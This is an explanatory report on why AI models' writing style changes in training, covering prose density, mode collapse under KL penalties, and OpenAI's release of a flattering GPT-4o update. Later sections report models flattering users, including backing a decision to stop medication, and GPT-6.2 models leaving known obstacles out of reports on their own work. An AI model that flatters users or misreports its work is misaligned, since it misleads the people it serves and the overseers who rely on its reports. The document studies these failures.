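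### Evidence for the density explanation

The best outside evidence comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which covers several companies' models. The paper collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models and, for some of these tasks, five smaller open ones. It counted features that earlier psychological research had linked to slow reading, including three or more nouns in a row, verbs made from nouns ("calendar it"), inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, and clauses that leave out an optional "that".

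To separate wording from content, they machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature became rarer after this, the model had used it where another wording would have meant roughly the same thing. For almost all the recent models, rare word pairs were more frequent in the original text than in the retranslated version. Machine translation tends to make unusual prose more conventional, which could exaggerate the effect. But the same procedure changed the small Llama models' text very little, so this tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

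The open Olmo family is the most useful for testing Kernion's claim, because its developers have released versions from different stages of training. The effects were larger in the instruction-following model than in the base model, which has had only pretraining, and larger still in the reasoning model. This pattern would be expected if training on mathematics and code made prose denser, but it does not prove that, because the three versions differ in more than the amount of mathematics and code.

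Clark and colleagues then tested the effect of pressure for brevity directly. They trained a small open model to turn simple descriptions of events into sentences and penalised it for every word (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). The model learned to choose the shorter of two correct versions almost every time, whereas human writers vary their choice with the context. The preference spread to grammatical choices that the training had not covered. A penalty for length is therefore enough to produce some of this compression. The experiment can't show that Anthropic imposed such a penalty, and it did not involve one model explaining something to another.

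Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and chance would not easily explain the difference in eight of them. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite found that the distance between Claude's word use and that of human writers fell from 0.064 to 0.052. Both results are consistent with Kernion's view that the writing improved, but neither can show which change in training improved it. Clark and colleagues did not include Opus 4.6, so their results can't confirm when the decline began.

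### What would confirm Kernion's account

Anthropic could settle most of the question by training four copies of one model. One would train on the extra mathematics and code, one would practise writing explanations for models, one would do both and one would do neither. If Kernion is right about the main cause, the two copies that practised writing for models should write much denser prose than the other two. If the extra mathematics and code alone also made the prose much denser, having a model as the reader would matter less than he thinks. Anthropic could also measure density at intervals during training, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins, to see when it rises.

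Outsiders could run a different test by giving people and models dense and plain versions of the same explanations, then asking them questions about the content. If Kernion's account is right, people will do clearly worse with the dense versions, while models will do about as well or better. If the models also did worse, the dense prose would not suit them either, and a general pressure for brevity would be the better explanation. Outsiders could also check when the decline happened by running every Opus model from 4.6 to 5.5 on the same prompts, as long as Anthropic keeps the older ones available.

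### A leaking reward and the wrong reader

OpenAI rewarded a style that some users had asked for, and the trouble began when the style spread to everyone else. In Kernion's account, the model was rewarded for being understood by another model rather than by a person. An explanation of a bug succeeded if it let the other model fix the bug, however unpleasant a person would find it to read. No user had requested the resulting style, and it could develop without any reward that mentioned style.

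Kernion's account also depends on a style learned for one kind of reader spreading to another. If Claude wrote densely for models and plainly for people, nobody would have complained. Stating in each training prompt who the reader is might keep the two styles apart. In the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, an explicit request in the prompt stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. But the Nerdy prompt explicitly asked for playfulness, and the goblin habit spread anyway. It may matter that the prompt asked for playful language but not for goblins, though it would take an experiment to find out.

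The remedies differ more than the causes do. OpenAI could delete the reward that favoured goblins because nobody needed it. Anthropic can hardly stop training Claude on mathematics and code, so it has to add a reward that offsets the effect on Claude's writing. Kernion wants that reward to favour explanations that are concise and easy to follow, but these qualities can conflict. Measuring concision by word count would repeat the length penalty that led Clark and colleagues' model to compress its sentences. The score would have to reflect how well people understand the text, which takes more time and money to test than whether a program runs.

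## Why training narrows the range of styles

Training added the goblin habit, but it also reduces variety. A pretrained model asked sixteen times for a story about a lighthouse may write a ghost story, a letter home and a comic sketch. After post-training, it may write sixteen versions of roughly the same story. Researchers use the term mode collapse for this narrowing of outputs to a few forms. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, here a cluster of similar responses. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, connects mode collapse with the sameness known as "ChatGPTese" and with models that refuse to write poems that don't rhyme.

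Variety within a prompt is how much a model's responses differ when people send it the same request many times. Variety across prompts is how much its responses differ from one request to another. If a model always writes the same wedding toast and the same eulogy, it has no variety within either prompt, but the two may sound nothing alike. If both open with the same sentence, the model has lost some variety across prompts too. Someone who asks for one toast can't tell that everyone else got the same one. Regular users are more likely to notice phrases that recur across different requests.

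### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outputs. If style *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The effective number of styles is *e* raised to the power of the entropy, when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. Two equally likely styles give 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.4. Nobody can list every response a model might give, so researchers estimate entropy from samples or from the model's next-word predictions. These two approaches can give different results. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of predictions and on the variety of finished outputs.

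Another measure is the proportion of n-grams (runs of *n* words) that are distinct. Researchers also use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and average the distance between pairs of responses. A model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a story-writing test in which a score based on distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories' wording became more varied as their content became more similar. Neither score measures style directly, since stories with quite different plots could all have the same breathless tone.

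### The KL penalty and its formula

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version that entered this stage of training. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new, reference)

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each response *y*:

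KL(new, reference) = sum over y of new(y) × log[new(y) / reference(y)]

It is zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much a given divergence costs.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be a bad result even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the model could write only one thing.

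With the penalty, the optimum has a simple form. The reward r(y) equals β × log[exp(r(y)/β)], so the quantity to maximise becomes

−β × sum over y of new(y) × log{new(y) / [reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)]}

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper probability distribution, called the target here. The quantity to maximise is then

β × log Z − β × KL(new, target)

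Nothing the new model does can change the first term. The second is at its best when the KL divergence is zero, so the new model should match the target:

new(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result and shows, as a corollary, that every response the reference model could give keeps some probability, so the model can't collapse completely.

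"Some probability" can be very little, though. When comparing two styles, Z cancels and leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If two styles start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the result depends heavily on β.

| β | Share of better-rewarded style | Share of other style | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.79 |
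| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.00 |

At β = 0.01, only about one response in 22,000 would use the second style, so users would reasonably consider it gone. Even a weak preference could produce this reward gap. For example, a reward model trained on user votes could learn to score responses with bullet points slightly higher, and a small β would then make bullet points nearly universal.

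### Collapse among equally good styles

If two styles earn the same reward, the gap is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so training should leave their relative odds unchanged. Yet *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned policies often settle on a few courses of action even when others earn equal or nearly equal reward. The formula describes the best possible end point for one prompt at a time, so the narrowing must come from how training proceeds or from what the model can represent.

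Finite sampling is one cause. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to a prompt and scores each one against the group's average. In theory, equally correct solutions get equal scores and keep their relative frequencies. But each training step uses only a small batch, which rarely contains the solutions in their true proportions. A solution that happens to appear more often gets reinforced more often, and equal rewards don't correct the imbalance.

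The process resembles genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. As an exaggerated example, suppose that after each batch of eight responses the model adopts whatever mix of two styles the batch contained. If the model starts with an even split, the first batch contains four responses in each style only 27% of the time. After 20 batches, the average chance that two responses differ in style has fallen from 50% to about 3%. A style missing from one batch can't return. Real training changes the model much less at each step, so drift takes far longer, and a strong enough KL penalty would pull the odds back towards those of the reference model.

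Other algorithms fail differently in the same analysis. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, increasingly favours the more common solution until it dominates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, tends to even out the probabilities of preferred responses. This doesn't guarantee variety, because ten equally likely responses may all be rewordings of the same idea.

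A model may also be unable to reach the ideal distribution, a problem that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines for rewards that mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose one reachable model gives varied answers, 98% of them correct, with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. Another always gives the same correct answer, with a divergence of 4. At β = 0.01, the varied model scores 0.97 and the repetitive one 0.96. At β = 0.001, the varied model scores 0.979 and the repetitive one 0.996. All correct answers earn equal reward, but repeating one avoids the varied model's occasional mistakes. The paper presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, so it does not give a safe value of β.

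### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty averages over responses that the new model writes, which researchers call reverse KL. If the new model stops using a style, that style hardly enters the average. Forward KL averages over responses that the reference model writes, so every abandoned style keeps counting:

reverse KL = KL(new, reference)

forward KL = KL(reference, new)

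If the second of the two equally likely styles falls to 0.1% of responses, reverse KL is 0.69 and forward KL is 2.76. If it falls further, to 0.001%, reverse KL is still 0.69, but forward KL rises to 5.06. Reverse KL therefore limits the penalty for dropping a style. At β = 0.01 the penalty is at most about 0.007, much less than the 0.05 of average reward the model gains by always using the higher-reward style. With a forward KL penalty of the same strength, the optimum keeps the second style at about 5% of responses, roughly a thousand times its share under reverse KL.

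*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both penalties on models that write SQL, a language for querying databases. In one experiment, the model trained with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while the model trained with forward KL produced several. The main tests were less clear-cut. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of database questions and counted how many questions each version solved at least once in 16 attempts, which rewards having several approaches. On questions from the same set, the reverse and forward KL versions scored almost the same (71.8% and 71.6%), and both fell short of the original model's 75.0%. On a different set, the forward KL version solved 85.7% and the reverse KL version 80.6%, both below the original model's 93.2%.

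The direction of the KL penalty can't fully explain the loss of variety. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) note in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the usual way of estimating the penalty in GRPO incidentally minimises forward KL. They used that method and still saw variety fall. A penalty in either direction also protects only the variety that the reference model has. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the reference model's range, the penalty keeps the trained model close to that narrower range.

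### At which stage variety disappears

Early evidence suggested that the narrowing came from reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and with best-of-N, which samples several responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. RLHF reduced the variety of responses, both to the same prompt and across different prompts, while the supervised stage before it had largely preserved that variety.

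Karouzos and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in the open Olmo 3 models. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. Three lines of training start from the same base model. Think trains it to reason step by step before answering, Instruct trains it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without other training first. The table shows how much the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

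| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In Think, most of the loss in variety came during supervised training, which Kirk and colleagues had found fairly harmless. The likely reason is that just two other models wrote the answers Think learned to imitate, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's supervised training started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. That makes a good case for broad training data, although the two datasets also differed in other ways, and retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

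RL-Zero may have kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because training had changed its writing so little. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while Think's and Instruct's won more than 97% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety. On grade-school mathematics, where Instruct's reinforcement learning had a checkable reward, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

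Narrowing can also spread between prompts. Song and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics questions and compared the answers produced during training with an equal number sampled from the untrained versions. The models in training found correct answers faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained versions did. They also produced fewer different answers to questions they had never solved. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct, so if training on one question didn't affect the others, answers to the unsolved questions should have stayed as varied as before. But a model uses the same parameters for every question, and learning from the solved ones evidently reduced the variety of its answers to the rest, much as goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

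Some uniformity appears before post-training. *Too Categorical to be Human* asked people and models to rate imagined situations involving 15 emotions on scales such as pleasantness and effort. The models rated different instances of the same emotion more alike than people did. In Olmo 3 7B, this was already true after mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text, and none of the post-training methods changed it. The study covers how models rate emotions, not how they write, but it suggests that post-training may not cause every kind of uniformity.

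### Sameness across poems

Poetry provides some evidence on variety across prompts. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write about 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One model used "quiet" in 66%, and the Ministral family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about incarceration, models from two developers began "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

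The models use many different rhymes but repeat a few of them heavily. Even the least varied model rhymed nearly 3,800 different words, yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, however, and a smaller collection contains fewer distinct rhymes. Its top 1% is therefore a shorter list, which could by itself lower the human figure. The rare rhymes fit the KL formula, in which disfavoured outputs survive at low probability. But Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so their results can't show that training caused the repetition, which base models might also show.

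### Advice personas and the choice of judge

A model's range of personas can narrow, as its range of styles can. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to people's problems into five approaches: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that leaves the person no better able to decide, and cynicism. It compares popular human replies to 1,280 situations on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An LLM judge classed 46% of the human replies as constructive support, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of the models' replies. The effective number of personas was 3.87 for the humans and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. The size of the gap varied with other judges, but its direction did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because many people wrote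 the human replies and a single adviser would probably vary less than a crowd.

Kumar and colleagues then tracked constructive support across the training stages of Olmo 3 7B. It rose from 26.9% of replies in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final version. The rise appeared with all three judges, but a decline in the variety of personas appeared with only one, GPT-5.4-nano.

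These results are compatible, because a model that went from 75% practical advice to 75% reassurance would be much more reassuring but just as varied. The evidence that post-training made Olmo more reassuring is fairly strong, but the evidence that it made Olmo's advice less varied depends on who classifies the base model's replies.

### When narrowing is wanted

Some of the variety that models lose in training consists of wrong answers. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in embedding distance remained. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety was acceptable alternatives.

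Varied attempts can help a model solve a problem even when there is only one right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers to grade-school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, and its 16 attempts were nearly identical. When a model's attempts vary this little, asking again is unlikely to correct a wrong answer.

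Another good reason to narrow a model's range is to make its conduct consistent. Two people who describe the same chest pain should both hear that they need urgent care, and a model's honesty should not depend on random sampling. Uniformity has less benefit and more risk in fiction and on contested questions. On a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones, but millions of people who ask one model the same question could hear much the same argument.

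Advice should vary little between responses to the same prompt but a good deal across prompts. A model should comfort someone in crisis every time and usually challenge someone who is making excuses. Making a model more varied doesn't achieve this alone. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate the Reddit replies, it became as varied as the humans, but much of its new disagreement was cynical, and human raters ranked its advice above the original model's only about a quarter of the time. Some training methods try to restore variety more selectively by rewarding differences only among good responses.

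## What developers test before a release, and what they let through

In May 2025, a week after an update made GPT-4o start flattering users, OpenAI published the fullest public account of how a company decides whether to release a model. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) expects OpenAI's account to be remembered as one of the best summaries of how leading developers make release decisions.

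### The checks OpenAI ran

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on each candidate model. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers talked to the candidate in what the company informally calls "vibe checks" and judged whether its replies felt helpful and respectful. Safety evaluations covered misuse and the model's answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. If the candidate still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test.

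An offline evaluation finds only the faults someone wrote prompts for. A vibe check can find unexpected faults, but it produces an impression rather than a number. An A/B test covers real conversations but mostly records whether people liked them.

### How harmless changes added up to flattery

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

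It is easy to see how this could happen without any single change being at fault. Suppose an honest reply and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the primary signal scores the honest one 0.30 higher. Suppose also that there are three changes, each of which moves the balance 0.12 towards flattery, and that the KL penalty has a strength β of 0.05. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty then gives these shares:

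| Changes combined | Honest reply's lead in reward | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 23% |
| 3 | −0.06 | 77% |

In a hypothetical example, a team that tests each change separately finds flattery in about one reply in 40, which it could easily miss or forgive. If it tested the changes together, it would find flattery in three replies out of four. OpenAI has not published its weights or the size of each effect.

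The thumbs signal was a risky addition for another reason. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks flattery probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Someone asking about their own business plan has a stake in the answer that a hired rater lacks. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Thumbs-down clicks are fairly informative because people make them out of frustration, but thumbs-up clicks may come disproportionately from people who enjoyed being praised. He suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to exploit. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits OpenAI's own remark that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

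Memory may have made the flattery worse. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that the effect is hard to test because the developer has to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of invented users will cover everyone.

### Why nobody stopped the update

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the people in the A/B test liked the new model. OpenAI had evaluations of personality, but none of them tracked flattery.

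The A/B test result was much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the test also counted, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well in the test too. The test's measures were also too short-term. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

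A longer test might not have helped much if it had still asked people what they preferred. Tom's Guide describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of 11 models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models sided with people who brought them personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering responses and became more convinced that they were right. Developers have to test for flattery directly if they can't rely on users to object to it.

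Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly raised during the hands-on testing. The change in style came from a change in character that the testers had not been asked to look for. OpenAI then chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite their unease.

Lambert has some sympathy for this. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them positive, and says that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. Researchers also build their careers on raising scores, so they tend to trust what they can measure. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, is less forgiving. He says the company should definitely have had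 tests for flattery, since academics had been publishing on the subject for years. Even so, he asks what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A score is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

OpenAI finished rolling the update out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

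### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI's main promise was to let problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early and build tests for flattery. Its other promises were to offer several default personalities, gather broader public feedback and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

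OpenAI has clearly kept several of these promises. It scored responses for flattery and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. It also released the optional personalities, although one of them, Nerdy, led to the goblin problem. For public feedback, it surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI made some changes where they did not.

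The work on emotional reliance is harder to judge. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The company published the addendum only on 27 October, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores influenced the decision to release the update. According to OpenAI, the main metric is whether a response avoids content that its policies forbid, so a gushing reply that breaks no rule would pass.

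There is some outside evidence of improvement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. These findings concern the most harmful end of the behaviour, and ordinary flattery could have fallen by a different amount.

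Later system cards cover some of the promised topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, and performance in cases that users had flagged, as does its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Hallucination and deception, which OpenAI was only tracking in spring 2025, are now a regular part of its safety reports.

Developers can report a poor score and still release the model, however. In November 2026 thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a decline in candour, and so in character. OpenAI also found that the models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick them into harmful answers), so it adjusted what they would refuse. It disclosed the decline in candour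 but released the models without fixing it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the decline could be small, but it still seems to prioritise preventing misuse when deciding what has to be fixed.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Luna

GPT-5.2's writing got worse because OpenAI had chosen to work on other things, whereas the company had failed to detect the flattery in GPT-4o. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's prose unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, "and sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

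The announcements of the two models show the same shift. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it stressed natural conversation and help with writing. For GPT-5.2, it stressed spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly, listing technical writing as an improvement in one version. The complaints went beyond writing. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a reviewer who found a flatter tone and worse translation.

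Altman called the result a mistake but defended the decision behind it. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 but gave no date. He did not say whether OpenAI knew before the launch that the prose had got worse. A writing test would have been useful if OpenAI didn't know, but otherwise it would have changed nothing unless someone had been willing to spend time on the problem or delay the release.

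OpenAI seems to have traded some accuracy for better style in GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT. On 29 October 2026 it updated the model to give more concise answers and cut back on excessive flattery. Plus and Pro subscribers get this version only after using up their messages with the main model. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety addendum, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The new version's health scores also fell.

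| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The drop on MentalHealthBench is about three points. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not chance. These results don't prove that the plainer style caused the errors, because the same update may have changed other things. Still, OpenAI released a model that did worse on factual accuracy and health in order to improve its style, or at least despite those scores. In April 2025, by contrast, it had given the numbers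 more weight than its testers' judgment of the model's style.

As it had promised, OpenAI announced the Luna update, a fairly subtle change, and published its drawbacks, including the drop in health scores. But according to Infobae, the trade publication Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note had no example conversations or comparative results on flattery. Readers therefore can't tell how much flattery the update removed.

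### Leaderboards that reward style

Many people outside the company judge a new model by its place on a leaderboard, and when rankings are based on votes, a style that voters like can raise a model's place. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better response. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there in April 2025, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd. Findeis and colleagues found the experimental version wordier and more enthusiastic than the released one on nearly every prompt, so style probably explains a good part of the gap, though models trained differently may also differ in substance.

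Private testing makes this easier. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere Labs that Lambert cites, describes how companies benefit from a lack of transparency at Arena and reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. As with release candidates, luck alone puts the top score among 27 equally good variants about two standard deviations above their average. If the variants differ mainly in manner, the winner is the one whose manner voters like best.

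Arena's answer is a statistical adjustment called style control. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. With style control, the prediction has another term:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means countable features: the length of the response and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. In practice, each feature has its own *c*. Arena estimates *c* from all the votes at once, and the strengths reflect what the features can't explain. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer responses account for 0.25 of that. The adjusted difference is 0.16, so A would be expected to win only about 54% of the time if both wrote at the same length.

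Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024 and made it the default view in 2025, so padding an answer now helps a model's ranking less than it did. Enthusiasm is not among those four features, so a model that gushes in short, plain paragraphs keeps its advantage. The adjustment also takes away credit a model has earned when its long answer wins because it contains more. Style control stops the leaderboard from favouring bullet points, but it does not reward graceful writing, which counts only if voters notice it.

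### What the companies publish

OpenAI's Model Spec, which states the company's aims, already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but this made no difference to the update because no test enforced the rule. Since the rule was public, though, everyone could see that the flattery was a failure by OpenAI's own standard. Lambert makes the same point about Google, whose Gemini drew a backlash when it produced historically inaccurate images for the sake of diversity. He thinks people would have forgiven the mistake much more easily if Google had published a document saying it wanted Gemini to be factual about history.

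On 29 October 2026, the day of the Luna update, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, shows that the main material retired was style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the announcement, says that much of the detailed guidance was removed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that most of it was, and reports OpenAI's reason, which is that responses should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, as judged from the user's comments and context.

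OpenAI has in effect let users choose the model's style, but it has kept some firmer rules about character. The model should approach questions objectively. A user can ask for a particular point of view, but the model must not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. In one of the new examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give the arguments on both sides.

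The boundary between style and values is not obvious. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new texts and objected that "love humanity" and "be curious", which used to be whole sections, had lost their place under the heading of style. He does not think loving humanity is a matter of style, and by the definitions used here he is right, since it concerns values and conduct.

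The change also makes style harder to test. In 2025 OpenAI described the Model Spec as a statement of what it was aiming for when it trained and evaluated new versions. A tester can check whether a response follows a formatting rule, but only someone who knows what a particular person wants can check whether the model has adapted to them. The obvious source for that is the person's own feedback, which is the kind of signal that made GPT-4o too eager to please. Adapting to one user's stated wish for short answers is much safer than training everyone's model on users' approval, but the rule against telling people what they want to hear matters more now.

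CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the new Model Spec to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. thezvi thinks the two are diverging, because OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Neither kind of document helps much with prose. The public explanation for Claude's denser writing in 2026 came from one engineer's remarks, long after users had noticed it.

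Google has published less of this kind. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports a score for tone, but the score measures only how objectively the model words a refusal.

All three companies publish numerical results for capabilities and safety, but none seems to have published a minimum score for style or character that a model must meet before release. This makes it very difficult for outsiders to check a promise to block launches over personality.

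### Whether style and character should block a launch

The main reasons to block a release are that it can reach a very large number of people and that users may not protect themselves. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it released the GPT-4o update, and Tom's Hardware now puts the figure at 900 million. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Tom's Hardware also cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that linked long conversations with GPT-4o to seven suicides and other deaths. The reports don't establish that the model caused them, but OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits. If people prefer the flattering model, as they did in the Stanford study, neither an A/B test nor competition between companies will remove the flattery.

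Careful monitoring after release may take less effort than long testing before it when a fault is obvious and the previous version is still good. OpenAI, for example, undid the update within days. But tracing the goblins took months, and OpenAI could not restore the prose quality it had traded away in GPT-5.2 by reverting to an earlier model without losing the gains in reasoning and coding.

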